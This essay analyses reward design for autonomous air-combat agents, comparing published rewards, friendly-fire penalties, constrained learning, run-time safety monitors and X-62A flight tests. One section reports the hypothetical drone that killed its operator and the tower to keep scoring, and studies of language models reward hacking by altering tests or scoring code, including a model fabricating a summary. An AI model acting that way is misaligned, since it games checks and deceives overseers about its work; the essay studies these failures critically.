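Lockheed's engineers could fairly object that they designed their reward for winning a contest of duels, not for missions such as escorting bombers. If fuel use didn't affect the score in the contest, they were right to leave it out. On this view, any mistake is made by whoever reuses the agent for something else.

This is mostly right, since a reward for a duel shouldn't be faulted for not describing an escort mission. But the reward also left out something that mattered in the duel, the opponent's health, and Pope and colleagues blame that omission for near victories their agent gave away. They left it out despite having the full scoring rule and a year to work on it, and a commander's wishes are much harder to write down than the rules of a contest.

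Lockheed froze its flying policies once they were trained, partly so that it could reuse them in new combinations. Pope and colleagues say that the company was adapting the work with the goal of full-scale deployment. The first step was to improve the simulation by adding imperfect information and other aircraft, from quadcopters to the F-22. These changes would help the agent fly in the real world, but they would not add friendly forces to protect or change what the agent was rewarded for.

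A frozen policy keeps behaving as its old reward trained it to, even in a new job. Suppose engineers put a new selector on top of Lockheed's three flying policies and gave it a perfect description of a wingman's duties. It could still only choose among three ways of fighting a single enemy. If it needed to stay two miles from the lead and watch the sky, none of the three policies would do that. Lockheed's design does allow engineers to add a fourth policy, but they would first have to notice that one was missing.

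### The drone that attacked its operator, and some real cases

The best-known story about a military drone with an incomplete reward is hypothetical. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that hunted missile sites and needed a human's permission to strike. It "got its points by killing that threat", in the words that Verdict quotes, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using, according to PolitiFact. Hamilton soon said that he "mis-spoke" and that this was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run such an experiment, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The story is therefore not evidence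 of how drones behave, but it is a decent illustration of an incomplete reward, because the drone was penalised for killing the operator and not for destroying the tower.

Language models provide evidence that training on flawed rewards can cause trouble. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores on programming tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code. The rate of such exploits varies between models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), it ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every leading model tested exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement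 learning for reasoning, the training raised the rate of exploitation by between 32 and 170 percent. Telling a model not to exploit the flaw, or letting it give up on the task, reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. In one setting, a program checked only that each answer existed and had the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that one of the articles it had to summarise was missing, read the program, and made up a summary.

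## What happens when the missing terms are added to the reward?

Since the AlphaDogfight contest, several research groups have added terms for what incomplete rewards left out. Some penalise hitting a friendly aircraft, some penalise each shot, and some reward a whole team for its result. These terms are fairly easy to write but much harder to weight correctly.

### Six rewards written since the contest

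The six rewards compared here come from three research groups, so they are only a sample of the field. None has a term for fuel, and none gives the agents a purpose beyond surviving and defeating the enemy. Gorton and colleagues suggest that such gaps persist because simple goals, such as shooting down an enemy or not getting shot, are easier to express in a reward that an agent can learn from, while rules for working together are hard to write down.

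In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (2023), Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues included friendly aircraft in the reward. They trained teams of simulated fighters with one policy for fighting, another for escaping, and a "commander" policy that chose between them for each aircraft. The fight policy gained 1 to 2 points for destroying an enemy, and lost 2 for destroying a friend and 5 for flying off the map. It could also observe the nearest friendly aircraft. Lockheed's agent had neither this information nor a penalty for destroying a friend. However, only the commander policy was penalized when an aircraft was shot down, and it lost 1 point.

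Part of the points for a kill came from an ammunition bonus, which the paper gives as

(c_max − c_rem) / c_max

where c_max is the full load and c_rem is what remains. Selmonaj and colleagues meant this to encourage efficiency, but as printed it does the reverse. An aircraft that starts with 200 rounds gets a bonus of 0.1 for a kill after 20 rounds and 0.9 for a kill after 180. This may be a misprint, although the same formula appears in the group's next paper, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. That version, from May 2025, also takes 2 points from the fight policy when an enemy shoots it down.

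In October 2025 the group replaced the bonus with a penalty of 0.1 points per shot and raised the penalty for crashing or being destroyed to 5 (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Their attack policy earns 10 points for a kill from directly behind and only 1 for a kill from head-on. By the indifference-point test, it should fight for a shot from behind if its chance of winning is at least one in three, but attack head-on only if that chance is at least five in six. Lockheed's shooter policies had no such incentive to prefer one direction over the other.

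The penalty for shooting has much less effect. The simulated gun has an 80 percent chance of destroying an aircraft in its weapon engagement zone at each step, so even a head-on shot earns 0.8 points on average, against a penalty of 0.1. The penalty discourages firing when no aircraft is in the zone but gives the agent no reason to save a round for a more important target.

The October paper also dropped the penalty for hitting a friend. Selmonaj and colleagues trained the flying policies one-on-one, with only the nearest enemy in their observations, because they thought observing more aircraft might add noise and make precise control harder. They then flew these policies in teams of up to ten. The simulator was now far more realistic, with three-dimensional flight physics instead of a flat map, but the policies that aimed and fired no longer had any information about friendly aircraft.

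A launch penalty can be too small to matter. In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a single missile, a reward of 800 points for a hit and a penalty of 6 points for launching. By itself, that penalty deters only shots with less than a 0.75 percent chance of hitting. If the agent waits for a good shot, it is probably because missing with its only missile would end its chance at the 800 points.

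Li and colleagues also gave no points for ramming the opponent, but their agent learned to do it as a second way of bringing the target down. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that every other term in the reward is zero or negative, so an agent that ends the fight early stops losing points. If it is losing half a point per step, a collision saves it about 50 points after discounting. The reward had no penalty for losing the aircraft, and it probably needed one to discourage ramming.

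Two papers from 2026 are explicitly about cooperation. One of them, *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026), uses a reward for two-against-two fights that gives a weight of 0.3 to the team's result, 0.4 to pointing at a nearby enemy and 0.3 to the threat from an incoming missile. Li, Liu and Gao chose these weights "empirically" and kept them fixed. An aircraft can gain up to 0.4 points per step for aiming at a close enemy and lose at most 0.3 as a missile closes in, so the reward for holding its aim can exceed the penalty until the missile hits. Each aircraft observes itself, the nearest enemy and the nearest missile, but nothing about its teammate.

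In *DRG-MAPPO*, agents observe their teammates, and the whole team gains or loses points when any aircraft goes down. The reward has no separate term for cooperation. In one fight shown in the paper, a "supporter" aircraft drew the enemy's fire while the "leader" attacked from the side. This is close to what a commander might want from an attritable wingman. But a learned policy assigns the roles according to the situation, and the penalty for losing a teammate is the same whichever one it is. If one of the two aircraft had a human pilot, nothing in the reward would stop the policy from using that aircraft to draw fire.

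*DRG-MAPPO* also trains its agents to predict which enemy should be the main target. An enemy ranks higher if friendly missiles are already tracking it. This encourages both aircraft to fire at the same enemy, and the reward doesn't penalize the extra missiles. This target training isn't part of the reward, so someone who checked only the reward would miss it.

| Reward | Own survival | Fuel | Weapons | Other friendly aircraft | Flight lead | Mission |
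| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selmonaj and colleagues, 2023 | −1 for being shot down, commander only | None | Ammunition bonus, reversed as printed | −2 for destroying one | None | None |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Altitude penalty only; the opponent never shoots | None | −6 per launch | Absent | Absent | None |
| Selmonaj and colleagues, May 2025 | −2 for being shot down | None | Ammunition bonus, reversed as printed | −2 for destroying one | None | None |
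| Selmonaj and colleagues, October 2025 | −5 for crashing or being destroyed | None | −0.1 per shot | None | None | None |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Penalty for a nearby missile | None | Observed but unrewarded | Only through the team's result | None | Winning the fight |
| *DRG-MAPPO*, 2026 | Penalty for a nearby missile, plus a charge for being destroyed | None | Observed but unrewarded | Shared charge for each loss | Same as any teammate | Winning the fight |

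### A wider penalty for friendly fire

The May 2025 paper goes further than the others by testing the effect of giving friendly aircraft more weight in the reward. In it, Selmonaj and colleagues compared three versions of their fight reward in two-against-two battles.

The fights took place at constant altitude on a square map 30 kilometres across. Each team had two aircraft, one of each type. The first type was more agile and carried rockets and a cannon with a range of 2 kilometres. The second had only a cannon, but with a range of 4.5 kilometres. The learning agents started with 200 cannon rounds, and the type that carried rockets had 5. Their opponents had 400 rounds and 8 rockets, and followed a script that attacked the closest agent and sometimes fled at random. After training, the researchers tested each version in 1,000 fights.

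Under the original reward, an agent lost 2 points for destroying its teammate. The teammate lost nothing directly, because the penalty for being destroyed applied only to enemy fire. The extended version also took 2 points from the teammate, to make the agents more careful.

The shooter's own penalty stayed at 2, so the experiment doesn't show what a heavier one would have done. The two teammates were also always different types of aircraft, and each type had its own neural network, apart from one shared layer. The extra penalty therefore mostly taught the potential victim to stay out of the way. This is useful because a clear avenue of fire depends on both pilots.

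The extended penalty reduced friendly fire and notably increased draws. The researchers' charts also show slightly fewer enemy aircraft destroyed and slightly fewer agents lost. They interpret these changes as more cautious behaviour. They kept the original reward because it performed best in the test fights, and concluded that accepting the risk of friendly fire "can still enhance combat performance".

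That conclusion depends on how Selmonaj and colleagues measured performance. A team won if it destroyed both opponents, lost if both its own aircraft were destroyed, and drew if each side had a survivor at the end. An agent that shot down both enemies and its own teammate therefore still won. It would also have kept a positive score in most cases, since two kills earn between 2 and 4 points and the friendly kill loses 2. Selmonaj and colleagues had tried to set the penalties high enough for failures to outweigh successes, and the penalty does outweigh the two kills when an agent destroys both enemies and then leaves the map.

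As an invented example, suppose that in 1,000 fights the original reward produces 700 wins and 60 friendly kills, and the extended one produces 640 wins and 30 friendly kills. The extended reward gives up 60 wins to save 30 friendly aircraft, so a commander should prefer it if one friendly aircraft is worth more than two wins. The extra draws may not bother the commander, since an escort can succeed without a kill.

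The researchers' choice can be defended. They built their system to explore tactics in simulation, where friendly fire kills nobody, and an agent that avoids friendly fire by avoiding combat isn't much use as a wingman. Because every kind of event became less frequent, the agents may also have fought less without being more careful when they did fight. The number of friendly kills per enemy kill would measure care better than either count alone, because it stays the same when both counts fall by the same proportion.

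### Sharing rewards across the team

In the third version, each agent received its own reward plus half of its teammate's, so its reward depended partly on what happened to another aircraft. If an enemy shot down the teammate, the agent lost 1 point, half the penalty for its own destruction. Of the rewards in the group's three papers, this one comes closest to penalizing the loss of the flight lead.

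The shared reward performed worst of the three. In training, the agile aircraft with rockets did better than under the original reward, but the other type did worse. Selmonaj and colleagues attribute this to the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which agent's actions earned a shared reward. They suspect it can produce "lazy" agents, which let their teammates do the work.

It is easy to see how sharing could make an agent lazy. Suppose a kill is worth 1.5 points and being shot down costs 2. An agent that receives only its own reward should attack if its chance of winning is above 57 percent, because

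1.5p > 2(1 − p)

when p is more than 0.57. Now suppose the agents share rewards, and the teammate will certainly destroy the enemy if the agent leaves it alone. The agent then gets 0.75 points without taking any risk, so making the kill itself gains it only another 0.75. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 73 percent.

Holding back may be the right decision here. If the teammate is sure to destroy the enemy, a supporting pilot should let it do so and watch for other enemies. But while sharing the reward reduced the agent's incentive to fight, Selmonaj and colleagues gave it no reward for watching the sky, covering its teammate or reporting what it observed.

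Other results suggest that shared rewards can work. RAND's strike aircraft learned to cooperate with jammers and decoys, whose contribution would not count under a reward for individual kills. *DRG-MAPPO*, which used a team reward, reached a win rate of 87 percent in training. A shared reward probably helps more when the aircraft have different tasks than when they are all trying to shoot down the same enemies.

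### Too small to matter, too large to fight

The friendly-fire experiment tried only two settings, but a simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of such a penalty. Let an agent's shot have a probability k of destroying an enemy, which earns V points, and a probability f of destroying a friend, which costs F points. The agent gains by firing if

kV > fF

so it accepts any risk to a friend below kV/F. In the table, k is 40 percent and V is 1.5, roughly the middle of the range in the 2023 and May 2025 rewards. The three shots carry different risks of hitting a friend.

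| Penalty for hitting a friend | Highest risk the agent accepts | Friend close to the line of fire (20% risk) | Friend crossing farther away (2%) | Friend well clear (0.1%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30% | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| 20 | 3% | Holds fire | Fires | Fires |
| 200 | 0.3% | Holds fire | Holds fire | Fires |
| 2,000 | 0.03% | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |

With the penalty of 2 that Selmonaj and colleagues used for killing a teammate, the agent would take a shot that had a one-in-five chance of killing its teammate. With a penalty of 2,000, it would never fire in a battle where there is always some small risk of hitting a teammate, and most of its fights would end in draws.

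A heavy penalty for hitting friends can also stop an agent from learning to shoot. Early in training it fires more or less at random, so it hits friends often and enemies rarely, and it may stop firing before it has learned to aim. Raising the penalty gradually, as Knox and colleagues suggest for car crashes, could help.

Weights that suit one mission may be wrong for another. A commander who sends aircraft to patrol a quiet border might want a penalty of 200, which rules out a shot with a 2 percent risk. If an enemy is about to fire on the flight lead, however, destroying it might be worth 15 points instead of 1.5. With the same penalty, the wingman should then accept a risk of up to 3 percent and take the shot. If the reward still values every kill at 1.5, the wingman will hold its fire and the lead may be shot down. The designer has to make the values change with the situation or let a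 human set the weights in flight.

The May 2025 paper gives an example of a badly weighted term. Selmonaj and colleagues wanted an escape policy that would keep aircraft alive. Its basic reward consisted only of penalties: 2 points for being destroyed by an enemy, 2 for destroying a friend and 5 for leaving the map. They then added 0.1 points for every step that an aircraft spent more than 13 kilometres from its opponents, and subtracted 0.1 for every step within 6 kilometres. These changes encouraged distance, which makes an aircraft harder to hit. In another version, an aircraft earned the extra points only if it also flew fast.

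Both additions slightly shortened the agents' survival in training. The agents also lost more test fights, especially with the reward for speed, because fast aircraft flew off the map more often. The researchers explain that an agent could collect so many small rewards that its total stayed positive even after it was destroyed. At 0.1 points per step, 20 good steps make up for being shot down and 50 make up for leaving the map, and a fight could last 300 steps. Their 2023 paper used the same distances with rewards of only 0.01.

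Discounting probably made the problem worse. At the discount rate used, a penalty 50 steps in the future counts for only about 8 percent of its value, so an agent heading for the edge of the map has little reason to turn until it is close. The simplest reward, with no points for distance, produced the longest survival, so adding the distance term reduced the survival it was meant to encourage.

### Choosing a reward by its results

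Designers can't predict all of these effects, so they often try a reward, look at the results and adjust it. The reward they choose therefore depends on what they measure.

This difficulty predates the contest's finals. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), doctoral research completed at Leiden University in February 2020, compared three rewards for computer-controlled aircraft in pilot training. The simplest gave 1 point for defeating the opponent and 0 for anything else. Toubman designed each of the other two to address a problem with it. The first problem was that rewards were scarce early in training. The second was that luck affects the outcome, so the same action may earn a reward in one fight and nothing in the next.

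Penalties for friendly fire also depend partly on chance. In Selmonaj and colleagues' simulator, a cannon shot destroys an aircraft in its cone with a probability of 70 or 85 percent, depending on the type of aircraft firing. An agent that shoots with its teammate in the cone will therefore sometimes lose 2 points and sometimes nothing for the same mistake.

Toubman's agents learned by changing the weights of written rules, such as when to fire or turn away. A win added up to 50 to the weight of each rule the agent had used, while a failure subtracted at most 25. Toubman limited the subtraction so that a good rule wouldn't disappear after some bad luck, but this also made the agents more willing to take risks. With these numbers, a rule that wins one fight in three gains as much weight as it loses. (Other rules' results also affect its weight, because the total stays constant.) If the other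 two fights end with the aircraft shot down, the agent loses two aircraft for every enemy it destroys, yet these results don't lower the rule's weight.

Toubman also notes that the best behaviour for a simulated opponent may be whatever gives trainees the most valuable practice. An opponent that wins every fight doesn't necessarily do that. His experiment compared the three rewards by how well the agents performed, so he too had to use a proxy for what he wanted.

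Another weakness of trial and error is that a reward tuned for one learning system may have a different effect in another, as happened with the commander policy in the May 2025 paper. Selmonaj and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 points for sensible decisions, such as ordering an attack on an enemy that was close and nearly straight ahead, or an escape when an enemy had the aircraft in its sights. They tested the bonus with a commander that decided for each aircraft separately and with a single network that decided for the whole team. The table shows the results when the commander could choose among three enemies.

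| Commander's design | Bonus | Wins | Losses | Share of orders to escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decides for each aircraft separately | No | 47.4% | 26.7% | 8.8% |
| Decides for each aircraft separately | Yes | 48.2% | 26.3% | 15.1% |
| Decides for the whole team | No | 55.5% | 18.8% | 15.2% |
| Decides for the whole team | Yes | 59.9% | 16.9% | 6.3% |

The same bonus made one commander order more escapes and cut the other's escape orders by more than half. Some of this may be chance, since training results vary from run to run. But anyone who set the bonus while watching only the first commander would have expected it to make the second more cautious too. Wins rose in both designs, so the win rate did not show this difference.

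### Tests that would reveal a wrong weight

Win rates can hide such changes, so designers need tests in which the right decision depends on the value they are checking. The most useful tests come in pairs that differ in only one respect. If a wingman should fire when its lead is two miles to the side but not when the lead is crossing in front, a designer can run the same attack with the lead in each position. The designer can then move the lead gradually from one position to the other to find where the agent stops firing, and ask a pilot whether that point is reasonable.

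| What the test varies | Sign that the weight is too low | Sign that it is too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend's distance from the line of fire | Fires with the friend almost in the way | Holds fire with the friend miles clear |
| Fuel at the start of the fight | Fights on past bingo | Leaves with plenty of fuel to spare |
| Value of the target when one missile is left | Spends it on a harmless drone | Lets a bomber through and takes the missile home |
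| The agent's odds of winning | Accepts fights the commander would decline | Runs from an enemy it could easily beat |
| How far an attack would take it from the lead | Chases a retreating enemy out of sight | Refuses an easy shot that needs only a brief turn away |

Some tests should remove the situation the new term was meant for. For example, Selmonaj and colleagues' agents trained with the extended friendly-fire penalty could fly a set of fights alone against one enemy, with no teammate to hit. If they still destroyed fewer enemies than agents trained on the original reward, the penalty would have made them timid in general. If they fought as well as those agents, they would be more cautious only when a teammate is nearby, as the designers wanted.

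A test can also remove the intended way of scoring. Li and colleagues' 2024 agent earned its 800 points with a missile, so its success rate in normal fights mostly shows how well it launches one. Starting the fight without the missile would show how readily the agent rams its opponent.

Ordinary fights are a slow way to check for rare disasters. If an agent flies 1,000 fights without hitting a friend, the true rate of such accidents could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 fights without hitting a friend. Starting every test with a friend close to the line of fire produces the dangerous situation far more often, but the designers then have to estimate how common that situation is on real missions.

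Designers can also train the agent several times with different penalties, such as 2, 20 and 200, and count the enemies destroyed and friendly aircraft lost at each one. Suppose raising the penalty from 2 to 20 saved 40 friendly aircraft per 1,000 fights but led to 10 fewer kills. Few commanders would object. If raising it from 20 to 200 saved one more aircraft but led to 300 fewer kills, the choice would depend on the mission. With real counts, a commander could choose between 20 and 200 before anyone combined kills and losses into a single score.

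## Can rules outside the agent, or orders in flight, supply what the reward lacks?

A missile's guidance system steers toward a target, but a pilot decides whether to launch the missile. A duel agent could have a similarly narrow job, flying the aircraft for the minute or two of a close fight while other software or a person decided whether to fight, watched the fuel and kept the aircraft clear of friendly aircraft. Designers would no longer have to fit a wingman's whole job into one reward.

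Keeping the other rules outside the agent has strong advantages. A reward that covers only duelling is short, and engineers can check the result against a clear standard. They can also correct a mistake in the fuel rules without another month of retraining the agent to fly. Crewed fighters already carry software that enforces a single rule. When an automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*).

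DARPA had a similar division of labour in mind for ACE, the programme that followed the contest. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes an AI that handles the dogfight while the human pilot concentrates on the larger battle. According to AFCEA's *DARPA Partners With Cubic Defense in Air Combat Evolution Program*, ACE treats selecting targets and choosing an engagement strategy as higher-level functions.

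### A selector can choose only from its list

Lockheed's agent already had two levels, with a selector choosing among three flying policies. Pope and colleagues found that the complete agent won at least as often against each opponent as the best of the three policies did alone, and far more often against many of them. The selector also used the policies in different proportions against an opponent that moved at random than against a copy of itself.

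But even a selector with a perfect reward could only pick the least bad of three ways to fight, because each of Lockheed's three lower policies did the entire task of defeating the adversary. In many other layered systems, each lower policy does one part of a task.

Pope and colleagues' selector can combine its three policies into new tactics during a duel, because it switches between them ten times a second. But all three policies lost points in training for pointing away from the opponent, so any mixture of them is unlikely to make the aircraft fly off to watch the surrounding airspace.

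Engineers could add a policy for returning to base. Lockheed's team did look for missing skills by examining the agent's results against individual opponents. If one opponent forced many crashes through the minimum altitude, for example, the agent needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics. This is a good way to find missing duelling skills, but it would never reveal that the agent can't return to base, because no test included a base. The selector would also need new inputs, since it had no fuel reading to indicate when to leave.

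Later designers have kept their lists short too. Selmonaj and colleagues limited their October 2025 system to a few flying policies because, they argued, real engagements favour simplicity and robustness. Each extra policy also takes time to train and test.

A human could do the selector's job and would know what the mission is for. Each order would still need a policy to carry it out, and that policy would have to start from whatever position the duel agent had left the aircraft in. Suppose a wingman escapes 95 percent of the time if it declines a fight, but only 60 percent of the time after 30 seconds of hard turning to aim its gun, because by then it is slow and the enemy is close. A "go home" policy that takes over at that point may fly perfectly and still lose the aircraft. So the skills aren't fully separable, and whoever starts the fight has to allow for the risk of breaking it off.

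### A cap instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning asks the designer for a limit where an ordinary reward needs a weight. The agent maximises its expected reward, subject to

expected total cost ≤ c

where the cost might be 1 for each friendly aircraft hit. A common way to solve this is to let the penalty adjust itself. The agent maximises

reward − μ × cost

and after each batch of fights the algorithm raises μ if the average cost was above the cap c, or lowers it (though never below zero) if the cost was under the cap.

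In an invented example, an agent gets 1,000 chances to shoot. Each shot has a 40 percent chance of a kill, which is worth 1.5 points, and the designer allows one friendly loss per 1,000 chances.

| Position of the friend | Chances | Risk to the friend per shot | Expected friendly losses if the agent always fires | Shots the agent takes under the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the line of fire | 100 | 20% | 20 | 0 |
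| Crossing farther away | 300 | 2% | 6 | 20 |
| Well clear | 600 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 600 |

Without a cap or a penalty, the agent would make 400 kills and lose about 27 friends. Under the cap, it makes 248 kills. It takes every clear shot, which uses 0.6 of the allowance, and uses the other 0.4 on 20 of the crossing shots. The penalty μ settles at 30, the value at which a shot with a 2 percent risk breaks even.

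If the crossing shots never came up, the same cap would allow two of the close ones, and μ would settle at 3. A designer who set the penalty by hand would have to find this new value, but the cap would stay the same. A commander can also understand the cap and argue about it.

However, the agent will lose leads up to the cap if that gets it more kills. Suppose an escort loses 20 leads per 100 sorties if it always chases enemies and 5 if it always stays with the lead. With a cap of 10, the agent will chase on a third of its sorties, which raises its kills from 20 to about 37 but loses 10 leads, twice as many as necessary. If the enemy is so strong that even the best escort loses 15, no policy can meet the cap, and μ keeps rising until the agent ignores everything except protecting the lead.

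A cap is also useless in a simulator with no friendly aircraft, because the quantity it limits is always zero there. The cap applies to an average over training, so nothing in the method stops the aircraft from taking a particular bad shot in flight.

### A monitor that can take the controls

Run-time assurance works during flight, using a separate program that monitors the aircraft and changes any command that would break a limit. The program doesn't depend on how the pilot or agent chose the command, which is useful when the agent is a neural network that nobody can fully interpret.

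Singletary and colleagues built a monitor called Guardrails and flew it on the X-62A test aircraft. Guardrails needs a simplified model of how the aircraft moves, a safety margin that is positive while the aircraft is within its limits, and a backup manoeuvre, which for these flights was a level 180-degree turn. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre now. As long as the smallest margin along the predicted path is above zero, the manoeuvre can still keep the aircraft within its limits.

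The monitor then blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − s) × pilot's command + s × backup command

s = e^(−βm)

With β set to 1, the backup has 5 percent of the control when m is 3, 37 percent when m is 1, and all of it when m reaches 0. If the pilot turns back toward safety, m grows and the backup's share falls. Older systems tend to switch completely to the backup, which can interrupt a manoeuvre that was nearly safe.

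In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in 14 scenarios over five flights. They set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a virtual fence and a limit of 4 g, and had the pilot try to break them. The jet stayed inside the fence and the altitude limits every time. It exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls have more complicated responses than those in the model. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the monitor intervened earlier than necessary near the floor.

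The tests involved a human pilot and no other aircraft. Singletary and colleagues list collision avoidance as future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation in which a neural network flew a model of the X-62A toward another aircraft and the monitor steered it away. The network had been trained by reinforcement learning to hold a height, heading and speed.

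A simple calculation shows roughly how a 500-foot minimum separation would affect a head-on gun attack. Suppose the two aircraft close at 830 feet per second, and the agent's aircraft needs half a second to respond before it can accelerate sideways at 4 g. Moving 500 feet sideways takes about 2.8 seconds after that delay, so the monitor has to act when the aircraft are still about 2,700 feet apart. If it acts only at 2,000 feet, they will pass about 235 feet apart.

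The contest's gun worked from 3,000 feet and the monitor would take control at 2,700 feet, so the agent could do only about 1 percent of the damage available in a full pass. This would nearly eliminate the head-on attack without changing the reward. But an agent trained without the monitor would still attempt the attack, and when the monitor took over, the aircraft would turn its side to the enemy's gun, a situation the agent had never practised. The designer should therefore train the agent with the monitor switched on.

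The calculation also assumes that the other aircraft flies straight. If the enemy turns the same way just as hard, the gap between the two aircraft never opens. A monitor can use the position and intended path that a flight lead shares, but with an enemy it has to allow for the most dangerous maneuver and keep the wingman much farther away.

### Which demands make good limits

A monitor works best when it can measure how close the aircraft is to breaking a rule and can reliably keep it from doing so.

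| Demand | What the monitor has to know | What it can do | Where it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a minimum separation | Both aircraft's positions and speeds | Turn away | The other aircraft turns unexpectedly |
| Keep enough fuel to get home | Fuel, distance home, wind | Head home | An enemy is in the way |
| Keep friends out of the line of fire | Where every friendly aircraft is | Block the shot | Positions are missing or out of date |
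| Protect the flight lead | Who threatens the lead and what would stop them | Nothing that is sure to work | The enemy gets through anyway |

Fire clearance is the easiest rule to enforce because holding fire is always possible, though it can be dangerous if the target is about to shoot someone. Enforcement depends on good data. If the last report of the lead's position is two seconds old and the lead flies at 800 feet per second, the position could be off by 1,600 feet. For a lead 10,000 feet away, the monitor would have to block every shot within about nine degrees of the last known direction. It also would not prevent a shot at a friendly aircraft that someone had labelled as an enemy.

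A fuel floor is nearly as simple. It is bingo fuel, recalculated as the aircraft moves. If bingo is 3,200 pounds and the aircraft burns 20 pounds a mile, chasing an enemy 30 miles farther from home raises the floor to 3,800 pounds. The monitor can end the chase when fuel reaches that floor, regardless of the agent's expected reward for the kill.

However, limits can conflict. Guardrails combines several of them by using the smallest margin, which worked in its tests because one level turn could satisfy the fence and both altitude limits. But a wingman at its fuel floor with an enemy close behind may be shot down if it heads straight home, and may not have the fuel to return if it stays to fight. Someone has to decide beforehand which limit the wingman may break, and that decision depends on the mission.

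Protecting the lead doesn't fit this scheme. A monitor could keep a wingman within three miles of the lead, but the wingman could obey that rule while an enemy shot the lead down. To intervene usefully, the monitor would need a backup manoeuvre that reliably saves the lead, and software that could fly one would already do most of what a good wingman does. Constrained learning does better here because its cost function can count how often the lead is lost, as long as the simulation includes a lead aircraft.

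### What the X-62A flights tested

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents, and AFRL's own agents fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range. Both groups stayed within the boundaries of the real airspace. DARPA says EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL supplied the ACE agents. It reports no major problems but some differences from the simulation results.

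In September 2023 an agent flew against a crewed F-16, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first test of its kind. The team trained and tested its agents for compliance with training rules, weapon engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the flights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but never had to during the dogfights.

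Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, told reporters there were "no violations of the training rules" in the campaign, according to The Debrief. That is an achievement, given that both aircraft in the contest routinely broke those rules. An agent that came no closer than 2,000 feet in a head-on pass would give up 84 percent of the damage the contest's gun could do.

Officials declined to give the AI's wins and losses, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that asking who won doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing. His point is fair, since the flights were about safety. The more serious gap is that the public accounts don't explain where the agents' good behaviour came from. Breaking Defense describes a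 team working hard to encode safety algorithms for the AI pilot, and AFRL credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting researchers fly revised agents within hours.

The agents may have learned to follow the rules, or separate software may have enforced them. Kohler's statement that no pilot used the safety switch doesn't settle this, because it doesn't cover automatic interventions. The difference would matter to anyone who moved the same agents to an aircraft without the X-62A's safety systems.

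Twenty-one flights are also too few to rule out rare failures. Even if a single unchanged agent had flown them all without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 13 percent of flights, at 95 percent confidence. In fact, the agents and software changed over the course of the flights, sometimes within a day.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the X-62A does not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. The published dogfights involved one AI aircraft and one opponent, and none of the accounts describes a flight lead in trouble or a friendly aircraft drifting into the line of fire. Hefron said that a fight in which a human and an AI pilot work together was a milestone still to come. Valpiani said at the same briefing that there was no way yet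 to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Kohler that dogfighting was only the problem the team had to solve to start testing AI in the air, and that "every lesson we're learning applies to every task". That is probably close to true for safety engineering. A method for keeping an agent out of closed airspace works equally well on an escort mission, but it won't teach the agent the purpose of an escort.

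### Orders from the flight lead

A human lead can supply the purpose that the reward lacks by giving orders. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 directed one of Anduril's YFQ-44A jets in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level directives. The jet's own software interpreted them and carried them out in real time, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov notes that the pilot commanded a single aircraft. Neither report specifies which directives the pilot could give or whose autonomy software the jet used, nor does *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026).

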